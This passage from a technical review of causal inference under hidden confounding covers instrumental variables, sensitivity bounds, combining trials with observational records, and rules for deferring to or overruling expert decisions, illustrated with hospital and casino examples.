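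The new methods did better than training on the approved loans alone, and their advantage grew as the hidden factor became more influential. Reweighting the approved loans by recorded covariates, as an analyst who assumed unconfoundedness would, did not clearly help. The version based on ranges did better than the version based on single numbers, even when the condition for single numbers held. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the exact formula divides one estimate by another, which makes it unstable, whereas the bounds are simple averages. The officers' behaviour was simulated, so the experiment does not measure how often real loan officers satisfy the condition.

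### Assignment that only looks random

Officials rarely assign cases by lottery. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe how the US patent office sorts applications by technology and sends each to a group of specialists. Assignment is effectively random only among the examiners working in that group at the time, so an analyst has to compare examiners within groups. In a hospital, the equivalent group might be the doctors on the same ward and shift.

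If the analyst misses part of the process, the bounds can be narrow and wrong. Suppose a triage nurse senses who needs the drug and steers patients accordingly, so that 70% of the lenient doctor's patients have U=1, compared with 30% of the strict doctor's. The bounds on the value of treating everyone are then 1.4 to 1.52 from the lenient doctor's charts, although the true value is 1.0. The strict doctor's bounds are 0.12 to 2.0. Because the two ranges overlap, the analyst can't detect the problem from the data.

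Even with perfect random assignment, part of the original confounding returns when there are many decision-makers with few cases each, because an analyst has to estimate each one's leniency from the same decisions whose effects are being studied. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend leaving each case out when estimating the leniency of the person who decided it.

### Decision-makers who differ in skill

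Monotonicity means that all decision-makers rank cases in the same order and differ only in the threshold they set. It fails when they have different priorities. It also fails when they differ in skill, because a less skilled doctor makes mistakes that a stricter but better one avoids. In a 2022 study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, variation in skill accounts for about 40% of the variation in leniency among radiologists.

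The usual ratio can have the wrong sign. A more cautious version of the informed expert might treat 60% of patients with U=1 and none of the others. She would then treat 30% of patients overall, and the average outcome across all her patients, treated or not, would be 1.1. The coin-flip expert treats 50%, and his patients average 0.75. If patients are assigned to the two experts by chance, the ratio is (1.1 − 0.75) / (0.3 − 0.5) = −1.75, so a drug that raises the average outcome by 0.5 appears to be very harmful. Her patients do better because she chooses well whom to treat, but using the ratio means attributing the difference to her prescribing less.

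The bounds do not require monotonicity, so they remain correct here and place the effect between −0.5 and 1.0. Because patients are assigned at random, comparing outcomes also shows directly that her patients do better than his. This comparison is more useful than the ratio to a hospital deciding whom to ask, and it requires neither monotonicity nor exclusion. If her patients do better partly because she explains the treatment better, her future patients will benefit from that too.

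Analysts can test monotonicity indirectly. If two decision-makers treat the same share of cases and rank them the same way, they make identical decisions, so their cases should have the same average outcome. The original informed expert and the coin-flip expert both treat half their patients, but their patients' average outcomes are 1.2 and 0.75, so they would fail the test. Non-random assignment or a violation of exclusion could produce the same result, so analysts cannot tell from a failure alone which condition is false.

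In *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024), Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues developed a test that uses all the relevant information in the data. They applied it to bail records from an earlier study by Stevenson, and the test rejected the design's conditions in cases of robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

The estimates can still be useful after a rejection. With many judges, it is enough that, in each case, the judges who would release the defendant are more lenient on average than those who would not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite Sigstad (2026), which studied courts where several judges sit on the same case, so disagreements in ranking are visible. Such disagreements were common but too mild to bias the estimates much. It is unclear how far this applies to medicine, where the evidence on radiologists suggests that differences in skill can be large.

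### How much randomness is enough

Most medical records contain no identifiable random assignment, but some chance usually enters each decision, as the discussion of Λ showed. In *Quantifying Sufficient Randomness for Causal Inference*, Knaeble, Osting and Tshiaba (2021) propose a method for calculating how much chance a causal conclusion requires. It covers binary treatments and outcomes.

They give every person two probabilities: a propensity p of getting the treatment, and a risk r of having the outcome without it. Both depend on everything about the person, recorded or not, and chance does the rest. The share of the variation in treatment that comes from differences between people is

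R²ₚ = Var(p) ÷ [E(p) · (1 − E(p))]

and R²ᵣ is the same quantity for the outcome. In a randomized experiment, R²ₚ is zero. If people's characteristics fully determine who gets treated, it is one. Knaeble and colleagues define the randomness of the process as 1 − RₚRᵣ.

Suppose the treatment has no effect on anybody. Any association between treatment and outcome must then come from people with a high p also having a high (or low) r. The covariance of p and r can be no larger than the product of their standard deviations, so the observed correlation between treatment and outcome, φ, can be no larger in size than RₚRᵣ. Turning this round, the treatment must affect someone if

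1 − RₚRᵣ > 1 − |φ|

The right-hand side is the threshold of sufficient randomness, T, and an analyst can calculate it from a two-by-two table.

In a study of 119,733 Swedish women, those with diabetes were 5.8 times as likely to have a stroke over eight years as those without. In a Dutch study, people who had smoked were 2.8 times as likely to have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition. The threshold for randomness is 0.87 for diabetes and 0.84 for smoking. It is slightly lower for smoking, even though that association looks weaker, mainly because only about 2% of the women had a stroke, and a rare outcome limits how strong the correlation can be. Both thresholds are high. If personal characteristics explained 16% of the variation in smoking and 16% of the variation in lung disease, they could account for the whole association in the Dutch data.

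Forty of the informed expert's 50 treated patients score 2, and none of her 50 untreated patients do. With a score of 2 as the outcome, φ is 0.82 and T is 0.18. Her propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 give Rₚ = 0.6. Even if patients' characteristics completely determined the outcome, the randomness would be at least 0.4, which is enough to conclude that the drug has an effect.

Assigning patients to doctors at random adds randomness to who gets treated. The lenient doctor always treats patients with U=1 and the strict doctor never treats those with U=0, so no finite Λ fits either doctor alone. But before a doctor is assigned, a patient's chance of treatment is 60% with U=1 and 40% with U=0. In the two doctors' pooled charts, Rₚ is only 0.2 and the smallest correct Λ is 1.5.

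An analyst still has to get Rₚ and Rᵣ from outside the charts, which Knaeble and colleagues call an inexact science. They suggest that genetic studies can help, since chance plays a smaller role in a highly heritable exposure or disease. Outcomes many years after the exposure may also be more random than early ones. Their model assumes that chance acts separately on each person, so a single coin flip that sends one whole town to the strict doctor and another to the lenient one would not count as sufficient.

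Passing the threshold rules out only the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody. The informed expert's charts pass it easily but still cannot show whether treating everyone is better than asking her.

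## Measuring hidden confounding with trials and clinicians' explanations

A randomized trial can answer that question for the patients it enrols. In the informed expert's hospital, trial patients who got the drug would average 1.0 and those who did not would average 0.5, so the hospital could see that her average of 1.2 is better than either. But most trials are small, and many leave out large groups, such as the very old. The hospital's charts cover everyone but may be confounded. Comparing the trial with the charts for patients covered by both shows how misleading the charts are for those patients, and may also reveal something about the patients the trial left out.

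### A lower limit on Λ

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the confounding in the charts is no stronger than a given Λ. (The paper writes Γ but uses Tan's model.) If the hypothesis is true, the range for the treatment effect at that Λ must contain the true effect, which the trial estimates without confounding. The test computes

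- T⁻ = (trial estimate − lower bound from the charts) ÷ standard error
- T⁺ = (upper bound from the charts − trial estimate) ÷ standard error

and rejects Λ at the 5% level if either statistic is below −1.96, meaning that the trial estimate lies too far outside the range for chance to be a likely explanation. The analyst starts at Λ = 1 and raises it until the test no longer rejects. That value is the lower limit. In large samples, it exceeds the true Λ at most 5% of the time.

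The running example is simplest with the value of treating everyone in place of the effect. The informed expert's charts suggest 1.6, and the sharp lower bound falls as Λ rises:

lower bound = 1.8 − 0.2Λ, for Λ from 1 to 4

A trial can distinguish the two hospitals even though their charts are identical. In the first, a trial gives 1.0, and the bound only falls that low at Λ = 4, so Λ must be at least 4. In the second, where doctors flip coins, a trial would give 1.6 and the lower limit on Λ would be 1.

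A small trial gives a weaker lower bound on Λ. If 100 patients get the drug and their outcomes average exactly 1.0, the standard error is 0.1 and the test rules out only values of Λ below about 3.0, even with unlimited charts. With 25 patients, it rules out only values below about 2.0.

Testing the effect, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues do, gives a lower limit on Λ of only about 2.2 in this example, even with unlimited data. The limit is this low because the informed expert's charts overstate the value of treating everyone by 0.6 and the value of treating no one by 0.3, and these errors partly cancel in the difference. Treating everyone has a worst case below her value of 1.2 only if Λ is above 3, so an analyst who knew that Λ was at least 4 would see that the charts cannot justify replacing her, but one who knew only that it was at least 2.2 might not. A trial report that gives the mean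 outcome in each arm is therefore more useful here than one that gives only the difference.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues checked the test on three real randomized experiments, including a marketing campaign that sent e-mails to some of 64,000 customers. They turned part of the marketing data into confounded records with a true Λ of 5 by keeping a biased selection of customers and hiding a covariate, such as past spending. The test did not reject values above 5, but its lower limit was often well below 5. The limit came closest to 5 when the hidden covariate strongly predicted the outcome. The bounds at a given Λ allow for a hidden factor that sorts patients almost perfectly by outcome, and most real factors bias the estimates less.

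### Hormone therapy again

De Bartolomeis and colleagues also applied the test to the Women's Health Initiative, the source of Kallus and Zhou's hormone data. They compared 16,608 women in its trial with 33,511 in its observational study. Epidemiologists had already traced much of the disagreement between the two studies to how long ago the women had started therapy. The researchers therefore ran the analysis twice, once with all the women and once without those who had used hormones before.

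| Outcome | Women in the observational data | Lower limit on Λ | Λ at which the effect could be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | All | 1.224 | 1.164 |
| Coronary heart disease | No previous use | 1.009 | 1.017 |
| Stroke | All | 1.207 | 1.172 |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.052 | 1.017 |

They flag a study as too confounded when the lower limit exceeds the value in the last column. This rule flags both outcomes for the full group. When the previous users are excluded, it flags only stroke, which fits experts' suspicion that other hidden factors affect the stroke results. A test for any confounding would have flagged all four cases.

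The pattern is encouraging, but 1.009 and 1.017 are very close, and the rule treats 1.017 as exact although it is also an estimate. The rule also tests only whether the sign of the effect is in doubt. The informed expert's misleading charts would pass this test, because the drug's apparent benefit remains at any Λ below 9.

The method assumes that the CATE is the same in the trial and in the charts for people with the same covariates. If trial participants respond differently, perhaps because they take their pills more reliably, the test may register the difference as hidden confounding. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) proposes examining this assumption by calculating how strongly an unrecorded characteristic would have to be related to both trial participation and the size of the treatment effect to change the conclusion. The analyst can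 then compare that strength with that of a recorded covariate, such as age.

### Why a trial gives no upper limit

A third doctor shows why even a perfect trial cannot cap Λ. Out of every 100 of his patients:

| Patients | Outcome if treated | Outcome if untreated | Share he treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

His charts are the same as the informed expert's, with 40 treated patients who had an outcome of 2, 10 treated with a 0, 40 untreated with a 1 and 10 untreated with a 0. A trial would also give the same results, with means of 1.0 and 0.5 and the same spread of outcomes in each arm. But he was certain to treat the first 30 patients, so no finite Λ fits his choices. Those choices depend on which patients would do well under both treatments, and the trial shows only how patients do under each one.

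The missing limit does no harm for these patients, because the trial measured the value of each treatment. It matters more when the charts include covariates and the analyst wants bounds that hold for each kind of patient. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that trial data cannot provide a useful upper limit in that setting without further assumptions. Without them, any method that is reliable for every possible population will almost always return the largest value on the scale as its upper limit.

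The proof relies on narrow groups of patients. Suppose the charts are accurate for nearly everyone but badly biased for one patient in 10,000, within a small band of age and blood pressure. A trial with 1,000 participants has about a 90% chance of including none of them. A trial of any size could miss an even narrower group. For patients outside the range the trial enrolled, the confounding could be of any strength.

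Fawkes and colleagues compare the problem to approving a generic drug. Regulators want evidence that the generic works about as well as the branded version, and a small study that finds no difference is not enough. An analyst who wants to trust the charts likewise needs evidence against strong confounding. The theorem shows that no test can provide it, because even when confounding is weak, a test will detect this no more often than its permitted rate of false alarms.

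An upper limit is possible if the bias changes smoothly with the covariates, which rules out narrow spikes. Fawkes and colleagues model the bias as a Gaussian process, a probability model for smooth functions. In an experiment with the infant-health data and 400 trial cases, their 95% intervals contained the true effect 83% of the time and were narrower than the alternatives' intervals. However, the simulated bias was drawn from a Gaussian process, as the method assumes, so the method could do worse on real data.

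### Correcting the charts

Some methods use a trial to estimate the bias and subtract it. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, write the true CATE as

τ(x) = ω(x) + η(x)

where ω(x) is the difference between treated and untreated patients in the charts and η(x) is the correction. They estimate ω from the charts by any standard method. Each trial participant then provides a rough estimate of τ: the outcome divided by the chance of treatment if she was treated, or minus the outcome divided by the chance of no treatment if she was not. These numbers vary widely but average to the true effect. Subtracting ω(x) from each and fitting a linear function of the covariates to the results gives the correction, which the analyst applies to everyone in the charts.

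The method assumes that the correction has a simple form, such as a linear function of age, that can be learned from the trial and still holds outside it. The effect itself can be arbitrarily complex. If the assumptions hold, the estimate converges to the true CATE even for kinds of patients the trial never enrolled. Kallus and colleagues point out that assuming a linear correction is weaker than assuming unconfoundedness, under which the correction is zero and therefore also linear.

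The assumption can still fail badly when the bias comes from the expert. Suppose the hospital with two wards runs a trial only in the informed expert's ward. The charts there show an effect of 0.8 and the trial shows 0.5, so the correction is −0.3. If the analyst applies the same correction in the coin-flip expert's ward, the estimate falls from the correct 0.5 to 0.2. Letting the correction differ by ward would not help, because the trial has no data from that ward.

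Correcting the effect is also not enough for deferral. To compare a treatment with the expert, the analyst has to correct each CAPO separately.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on test scores for 4,218 first-graders from the Tennessee STAR experiment, which began randomly assigning pupils to small or regular classes in 1985. They used between 10% and 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as the trial. They biased the remaining data by deleting the higher-scoring half of the pupils in small classes, and they removed the covariate that recorded the type of area. The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates from the trial or the confounded data alone. But deleting the top half everywhere probably creates a fairly uniform bias, the kind a simple correction handles best.

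### When only the trial's outcomes are available

Hospitals often cannot obtain the covariates from a trial. Privacy law may prevent a European hospital from sharing patient records with an American one, or an old trial may survive only as a list of treatments and outcomes. Aloui, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore use only the trial's outcomes in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders*.

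They train a neural network to predict both potential outcomes from the covariates and a randomly generated stand-in for the hidden confounder. The network must fit the charts, and its predicted outcomes under each treatment must have the same distribution as the outcomes in that arm of the trial. In the informed expert's hospital, half of all patients would have to score 2 with the drug, which lowers the value of treating everyone to 1.0.

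With more than one kind of patient, this doesn't show which patients' estimates are wrong. In the hospital with two wards, the value of treating everyone, estimated from the charts, is 1.6 in one ward and 1.0 in the other, an average of 1.3. A trial across both wards would give 1.0. Without a record of each participant's ward, the analyst knows that the chart estimates are too high by 0.3 on average, but not that the entire error is in the informed expert's ward. Aloui and colleagues acknowledge that matching distributions doesn't have a unique solution.

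The algorithm adds a second penalty that compares how predicted outcomes and trial outcomes vary with the covariates. Because the trial outcomes have no covariates, the algorithm pairs them with the covariates of randomly chosen patients. A model that satisfied this penalty perfectly would predict the same average for everyone. The penalty can reduce large errors by pulling estimates towards the trial average, but it also shrinks the estimated differences between patients who do differ, and a deferral rule depends on those differences.

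In simulations with more than 1,000 charts, 25 trial outcomes were enough to improve the estimates, and the gains levelled off at about 50. Aloui and colleagues also used three real randomized studies and added confounding by selecting people according to their outcomes. The table shows the error in the estimated effects, so lower is better. CorNet is an earlier neural-network method that uses the trial's covariates.

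| Method | Class size | HIV treatment | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data, no correction | 2.66 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| Kallus and colleagues (ridge regression) | 3.01 | 1.51 | 2.82 |
| CorNet | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Aloui and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

Kallus and colleagues' correction did worse than no correction, even on the class-size data where it had originally done well. Aloui and colleagues attribute this to the widely varying numbers that the correction has to fit. Their trial samples had only 128, 50 and 50 people, so this method may make estimates worse when the trial is small.

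### Randomizing some of the deferred cases

A hospital can also create its own trial by randomly assigning treatment in some of the cases its model would defer. The results apply directly to the other deferred cases because they come from the same hospital. The hospital can estimate both CAPOs from the randomized patients and the value of asking the expert from the patients she still decides for, then compare all three without choosing a Λ.

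In the informed expert's hospital, a trial of about 80 patients, half of them treated, would have an 80% chance of showing at the usual 5% level that the drug beats no drug. Comparing the drug with the expert takes more patients, because the gap is 0.2 instead of 0.5. If her average of 1.2 is already known precisely, the trial needs about 200 treated patients, or 400 in all if half go untreated. A gap of 0.1 would require four times as many. These figures are for patients with the same recorded characteristics, and separate answers for ten kinds of patient would require roughly ten times the number.

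Randomization would also worsen outcomes for those 400 patients, who would average 0.75 under a coin flip compared with 1.2 under the expert, a total loss of 180. If the hospital would otherwise have replaced her with a rule of treating everyone, keeping her gains 0.2 per later patient, which makes up for the loss after 900 patients. The hospital could reduce the loss by dropping the untreated arm as soon as it is clearly worse. In the coin-flip expert's hospital, randomization would not change average outcomes or add information, because his ordinary decisions are already random.

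Randomizing patients usually requires equipoise to be ethical, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. An interval that contains zero shows only that the records are inconclusive. The doctor may still know what a particular patient needs, and assigning that patient's treatment at random would be hard to defend. A more acceptable design is to ask the doctor first and randomize only patients for whom she has no preference, with their consent. But the results then apply to those patients, who may differ from the ones she feels sure about.

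Ordinary datasets may already contain some of this information. Kallus and colleagues note that when no evidence guides treatment after a certain prognosis, the choice may depend on who happens to administer it, so those cases can serve as an experiment. A hospital could make such cases easier to find by having doctors note when they have no preference.

Randomizing only deferred cases can miss the patients for whom the rule is wrong. At Λ = 4, for example, the rule based on CATE intervals defers only in the coin-flip expert's ward, where the charts are already sound. To discover the rule's mistake in the other ward, the hospital would have to keep sending the informed expert a random share of the cases the model would otherwise handle. This is easier to justify than randomizing their treatment, because these patients receive the usual care.

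### Asking clinicians why they treated similar patients differently

A trial can show that the charts omit something important without identifying it. The doctors who made the decisions may be able to identify it, because anything that influenced their choices must have been available to them at the time. Asking them to list every unrecorded cause of treatment and outcome is unlikely to work well. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing a doctor two patients with similar charts, one treated and one not, and asking what explains the difference in treatment.

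One example is mechanical ventilation in intensive care. In three large hospital databases, standard adjustment for recorded covariates suggests that ventilation raises the risk of death among the patients who received it. Experts would strongly reject that conclusion, so the doctors probably responded to signs of illness that the databases don't contain, such as visible difficulty in breathing.

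Plečko and colleagues compare several ways to choose the pairs:

- Match patients on all recorded covariates.
- Match them only on the estimated propensity score, which is easier when there are many covariates.
- Choose a treated patient who looks no sicker than the untreated one on any recorded measure, so that recorded illness cannot explain the decision.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the treated patient in such a pair tends to have higher values of the hidden factors. For the matched pairs, each hidden factor must make treatment more likely or leave it unchanged, and hidden signs of illness must tend to occur together. The result can fail if, for example, patients usually have either a hidden lung problem or a hidden heart problem but rarely both. The third strategy also fails if hidden and recorded illness are too closely related, because a patient who looks healthier on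 paper is probably healthier in other ways too.

If we pair a random treated patient of the informed expert with a random untreated one, there is a 64% chance that only the treated patient has U=1 and a 4% chance that only the untreated patient does. After a few pairs, she would probably name the factor. For the coin-flip expert, both chances are 25%, and any explanation he offered would be invented. If the first hospital then began to record U, a model could treat only patients with U=1 and achieve an average of 1.5, so there would be no reason to defer to the informed expert.

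Plečko and colleagues have not yet tried the design on clinicians. In a partly simulated test, they took real intensive-care covariates, hid ten conditions mentioned in the clinical notes, and generated new treatments and outcomes. They assumed an expert who notices every relevant difference and picks one at random as the explanation. Matching pairs on the covariates uncovered a hidden confounder most often, followed by matching on the propensity score, then random pairing.

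A second test used clinical notes and a language model instead of the doctors. The researchers trained the model to predict ventilation from covariates and notes, then chose 2,000 pairs of patients with similar propensity scores. For each condition that appeared only in the treated patient's notes, they deleted the mentions and recomputed the prediction. They counted the condition as a possible confounder if the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point.

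The researchers judged 17 of the 20 most frequent candidates to be clinically plausible, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and bleeding in the skull. The other three were pain, nausea and swelling. But adjusting for the plausible candidates did not significantly change the estimate, and ventilation still appeared to increase deaths. The researchers suspect that the notes mention even important conditions for only a minority of the patients who have them. The main confounders may also never have been recorded in the notes. The deletion test shows which words the model's predictions depended on, but the doctors may have acted on other information.

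Real doctors could mention things that nobody wrote down, though they might also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on instinct. Plečko and colleagues caution that the method finds possible confounders but does not prove that any of them is one, and that it may miss cues a doctor uses without being aware of them. A hospital cannot add such a cue to its charts, so it can benefit from the cue only if it keeps asking the doctor.

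## Asking the expert and then deciding

Deferral leaves the decision to the doctor, so it uses cues that she cannot put into words. A hospital could instead ask her what she would do, treat her answer as evidence about U, and then choose the treatment itself.

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, study rules that take two inputs: the recorded covariates x, and the treatment a′ that the expert would give if nobody interfered. For each combination, the best rule picks the treatment a with the highest value of

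E[Y(a) | A=a′, X=x]

In ordinary records, nobody interfered with the doctor's choice, so the treatment in the chart is the one the doctor intended. For a new patient, someone has to ask the doctor which treatment they intend before the decision.

Stensrud and colleagues call this rule superoptimal because it does at least as well as the "optimal" rule based on covariates alone, which it could reproduce by ignoring the expert's answer. It also does at least as well as the expert, because it could copy her answer. Without hidden confounding, her answer adds nothing useful to the covariates, and the superoptimal and optimal rules are the same.

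### The value of overruling the expert

Suppose the informed expert wants to withhold the drug. To decide whether to overrule her, an analyst needs the mean of Y(1) among the patients she would leave untreated, which is the number missing from her charts. If a trial or an instrument supplies the CAPO under treatment, the analyst can find the missing number by subtraction:

E[Y(1) | A=0, x] = ( E[Y(1) | x] − e(x) · E[Y | A=1, x] ) ÷ (1 − e(x))

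If the patients the informed expert leaves untreated were given the drug, they would average (1.0 − 0.5 × 1.6) / 0.5 = 0.4. They averaged 0.8 without it, so she is right to withhold it. The patients she treats would average (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.2 without the drug, compared with 1.6 with it. The best rule therefore follows her in both cases, and patients average 1.2.

The trial need not record what any doctor intended. The calculation needs only the two CAPOs, charts from the same population, and an expert who sometimes gives each treatment. In the second hospital, where the charts are identical but the doctors flip coins, a trial would give 1.6 with the drug and 0.8 without it. Subtraction gives these same two values whatever the doctor intended, so the rule treats everyone.

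There is also a shortcut. If a hospital follows every intention to treat and overrules every intention to withhold, it treats everyone. Overruling the second kind of intention is therefore worthwhile exactly when treating everyone beats leaving the decisions to the expert. The same reasoning applies to intentions to treat, so the rule is

- follow an intention to treat if the expert's mean outcome is at least the value of treating no one
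- follow an intention to withhold if the expert's mean outcome is at least the value of treating everyone.

The informed expert's 1.2 is above both 0.5 and 1.0, so the rule always follows her decision. The coin-flip expert's 0.75 is between 0.5 and 1.0, so the rule follows him when he wants to treat and overrules him when he does not. With him, the rule therefore treats everyone.

Stensrud and colleagues leave to future work the case where the CAPOs are known only within a range, but the shortcut can still settle some decisions. At Λ = 4, the informed expert's charts imply that the value of treating no one is between 0.5 and 0.875. Her value of 1.2 is higher, so the hospital should follow her whenever she wants to treat. Whether it should follow her when she wants to withhold treatment is unclear, because the value of treating everyone is between 1.0 and 1.75, a range that includes 1.2.

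### An expert worth reversing

A contrary expert notices the hidden factor but draws the wrong conclusion. He treats 20% of patients with U=1 and 80% with U=0, and his patients average 0.3. His answers are as useful as the informed expert's if the hospital does the opposite of what he suggests.

| Expert | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Copy the expert | Reverse the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
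| Informed | 1.0 | 0.5 | **1.2** | 0.3 |
| Coin-flip | **1.0** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Contrary | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **1.2** |

With two treatments, these are the only four ways to respond to a yes-or-no answer. Deferral is the special case in which a system that asks must copy the answer, so it can use only the first three. With the contrary expert, the best a deferring system can do is treat everyone, which yields 1.0.

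The restriction loses no value with the other two experts. Copying and reversing an expert give each patient opposite treatments, so their values add up to the sum of the two CAPOs, which is 1.5 here. Reversing is therefore the best option only when the expert does worse than both fixed treatments, and ruling it out then loses the difference between the worse treatment's value and the expert's. For the contrary expert, that is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per patient.

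The restriction can do more harm when the expert has more possible answers. With three treatments, there are 27 ways to turn the expert's answer into a treatment, and deferral allows only four of them. The restriction also prevents a hospital from combining opinions. Suppose two doctors examine every patient independently, and each chooses as the informed expert does. Treating unless both want to withhold the drug gives an average of 1.28, while deferring to either doctor gives 1.2.

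Stensrud and colleagues suggest the story of the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis as a historical case for reversal. In their account, women likely to have complications were sent to prestigious teaching wards, where more of them died of childbed fever because doctors came from autopsies with unwashed hands. This shows that the women sent there should have gone elsewhere, but full reversal would have been right only if the women sent elsewhere would have done better on the teaching wards. If those wards were worse for everybody, the best rule was to send nobody there.

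### Estimates from real records

Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to resampled data on 13,011 deteriorating patients in British hospitals, 10,478 of whom entered intensive care within four hours. Their instrument was whether the unit had more or fewer occupied beds than usual, and the covariates were age, sex and a score for organ failure.

| Decision rule | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% interval |
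|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 86% | 85 to 86% |
| Optimal, covariates only | 93% | 40 to 100% |
| Superoptimal, covariates and doctor's intention | 97% | 77 to 100% |
| Superoptimal, also using bed occupancy | 98% | 77 to 100% |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but the intervals for all three learned rules extend well below the doctors' 86%, so the study does not show that any of them would save lives. Getting point estimates from the instrument also required a strong assumption about the hidden factors.

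Bed occupancy appears in the last rule because it changes what an answer means. If doctors admit everyone on quiet days but only the most severe cases on busy days, an intention to admit is informative only on a busy day. The lenient and strict doctors from the discussion of instruments show the same effect. If the hospital pools their answers, the best rule treats everyone, for an average of 1.0. If it knows who answered, it can treat all the strict doctor's patients and follow the lenient doctor's rare decisions to withhold the drug, which raises the average to 1.05.

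Sometimes the data are enough to decide what to do after one answer but not the other. In a trial of 450 villages in northern Sumatra, researchers offered vitamin A for young children in a randomly chosen subset. Nobody in the other villages could get the supplement, so those villages show how children fare without it. Subtraction then gives the effect among children who took it, an increase in one-year survival of 0.32 percentage points. For children who did not take it, the effect could be anything from −33 to +0.69 points. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that children whose families would give them the supplement should have it, although the data do not show whether giving it to every child would help.

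### Gamblers who always pick the wrong machine

The idea of using an intention as evidence has an earlier history in research on bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Which one a gambler prefers depends on whether he is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino has studied these habits, and its machines can detect drunkenness, so it sets the payouts to exploit them:

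| Gambler | Chance of winning on the machine he prefers | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | 20% | 40% |

Half the gamblers are drunk, so players win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors test this by assigning gamblers to machines at random, and find that each machine pays out exactly 30%. Neither the casino's ordinary records nor the inspectors' experiment shows either machine to be better, and standard bandit algorithms do no better than choosing a machine at random.

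Combining the two sources shows which machine each gambler should play. Half the gamblers prefer each machine, and they win 15% of the time on the one they prefer. The second machine pays 30% of the time on average over all gamblers, so those who prefer the first machine would win (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 45% of the time on the second. The same calculation holds for those who prefer the second machine, so every gambler should play the machine he was not going to choose. The gamblers are contrary experts because their 15% win rate is below the 30% average for either machine.

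Bareinboim and colleagues built this comparison into Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that picks each option in proportion to how likely it is to be the best. They ran 1,000 simulated games of 1,000 rounds each and measured how many fewer wins each version got than a player who could see everything. The ordinary algorithm fell about 150 wins short per game. A version that took the gambler's intention into account fell about 11 short, and one that also started with the casino's ordinary records fell about 1 short. The records help because they already show what happens when gamblers follow their intentions, so the algorithm only has to learn what happens when it overrules them.

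To learn those results directly, an experimenter can stop each person just before they choose, record what they intend to do, and then randomize. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, generalize this procedure and work out which other quantities an experiment can measure, given that nobody can go back in time and give the same patient a different treatment. Patient preference trials in medicine use a similar design, in which participants say which treatment they would choose and are then randomized.

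Recording the expert's intended treatment matters most when there are more than two treatments. Subtraction then gives the mean of Y(a) across all patients to whom the expert would have given a treatment other than a, but not for each intended treatment separately. A trial that records intentions can estimate each group's outcomes directly.

### Correcting a forecast after paying for it

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to prediction. Its example is a weather model that follows day-to-day changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high by the same amount. The model's answer may be worth the fee only after that error is removed.

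In each round, their system either uses its own free prediction or pays an expert, who may be a person or another model. Before seeing the expert's answer, the system fixes a correction that depends on how far the answer will turn out to be from its own prediction. The final prediction is

expert's answer + correction(expert's answer − system's own prediction)

The system learns the corrections from past answers, using one formula specific to each expert and another shared by all of them. The corrections are poor at first, so a useful expert can seem not worth asking. If the system then stops asking that expert, it gets no new answers that could reveal the mistake. The algorithm therefore favours experts whose corrected error could still be low. Under the paper's assumptions, its average extra cost per round, compared with the best available choices of expert and correction, shrinks towards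 zero. On four test datasets, a version with cubic corrections had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

Learning is much easier in this setting than in treatment decisions because the system sees the true outcome in every round. Asking for a forecast does not change the weather, so the system can check each answer and compute what any correction would have achieved. A hospital that follows a doctor's intention never sees what would have happened if it had overruled her. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm can therefore learn to correct a contrary forecaster from ordinary experience, but correcting the contrary doctor requires a trial, an instrumental variable or some other source for the missing outcomes.

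### How often the system has to ask

Asking about every patient would save the expert no time. When there are two treatments and the CAPOs are known, the system doesn't need to do this. The covariates alone determine whether it should copy the expert's choice, reverse it or use a fixed treatment, and it needs to ask only in the first two cases. In the hospital with one ward for each expert, it would ask the informed expert about all her patients and never ask the coin-flip expert. It would ask more questions than a deferral system only where it would reverse the expert's answer.

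*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows how to compute the best policy for treatment over many visits when there is a limit on how often the system may ask. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between optimality and autonomy.

An expert who performs poorly can still be worth asking. In a simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, a physician who could see patients' mood and social circumstances did worse than random treatment. A program that was given the exact effects of treatment on patients, but not those two factors, did no better than random. When the program was also given the physician's intended treatment, it outperformed both the physician and the original program. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the physician's answer adds nothing if the physician relies only on information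 the program already has.

### Answers that change once they have consequences

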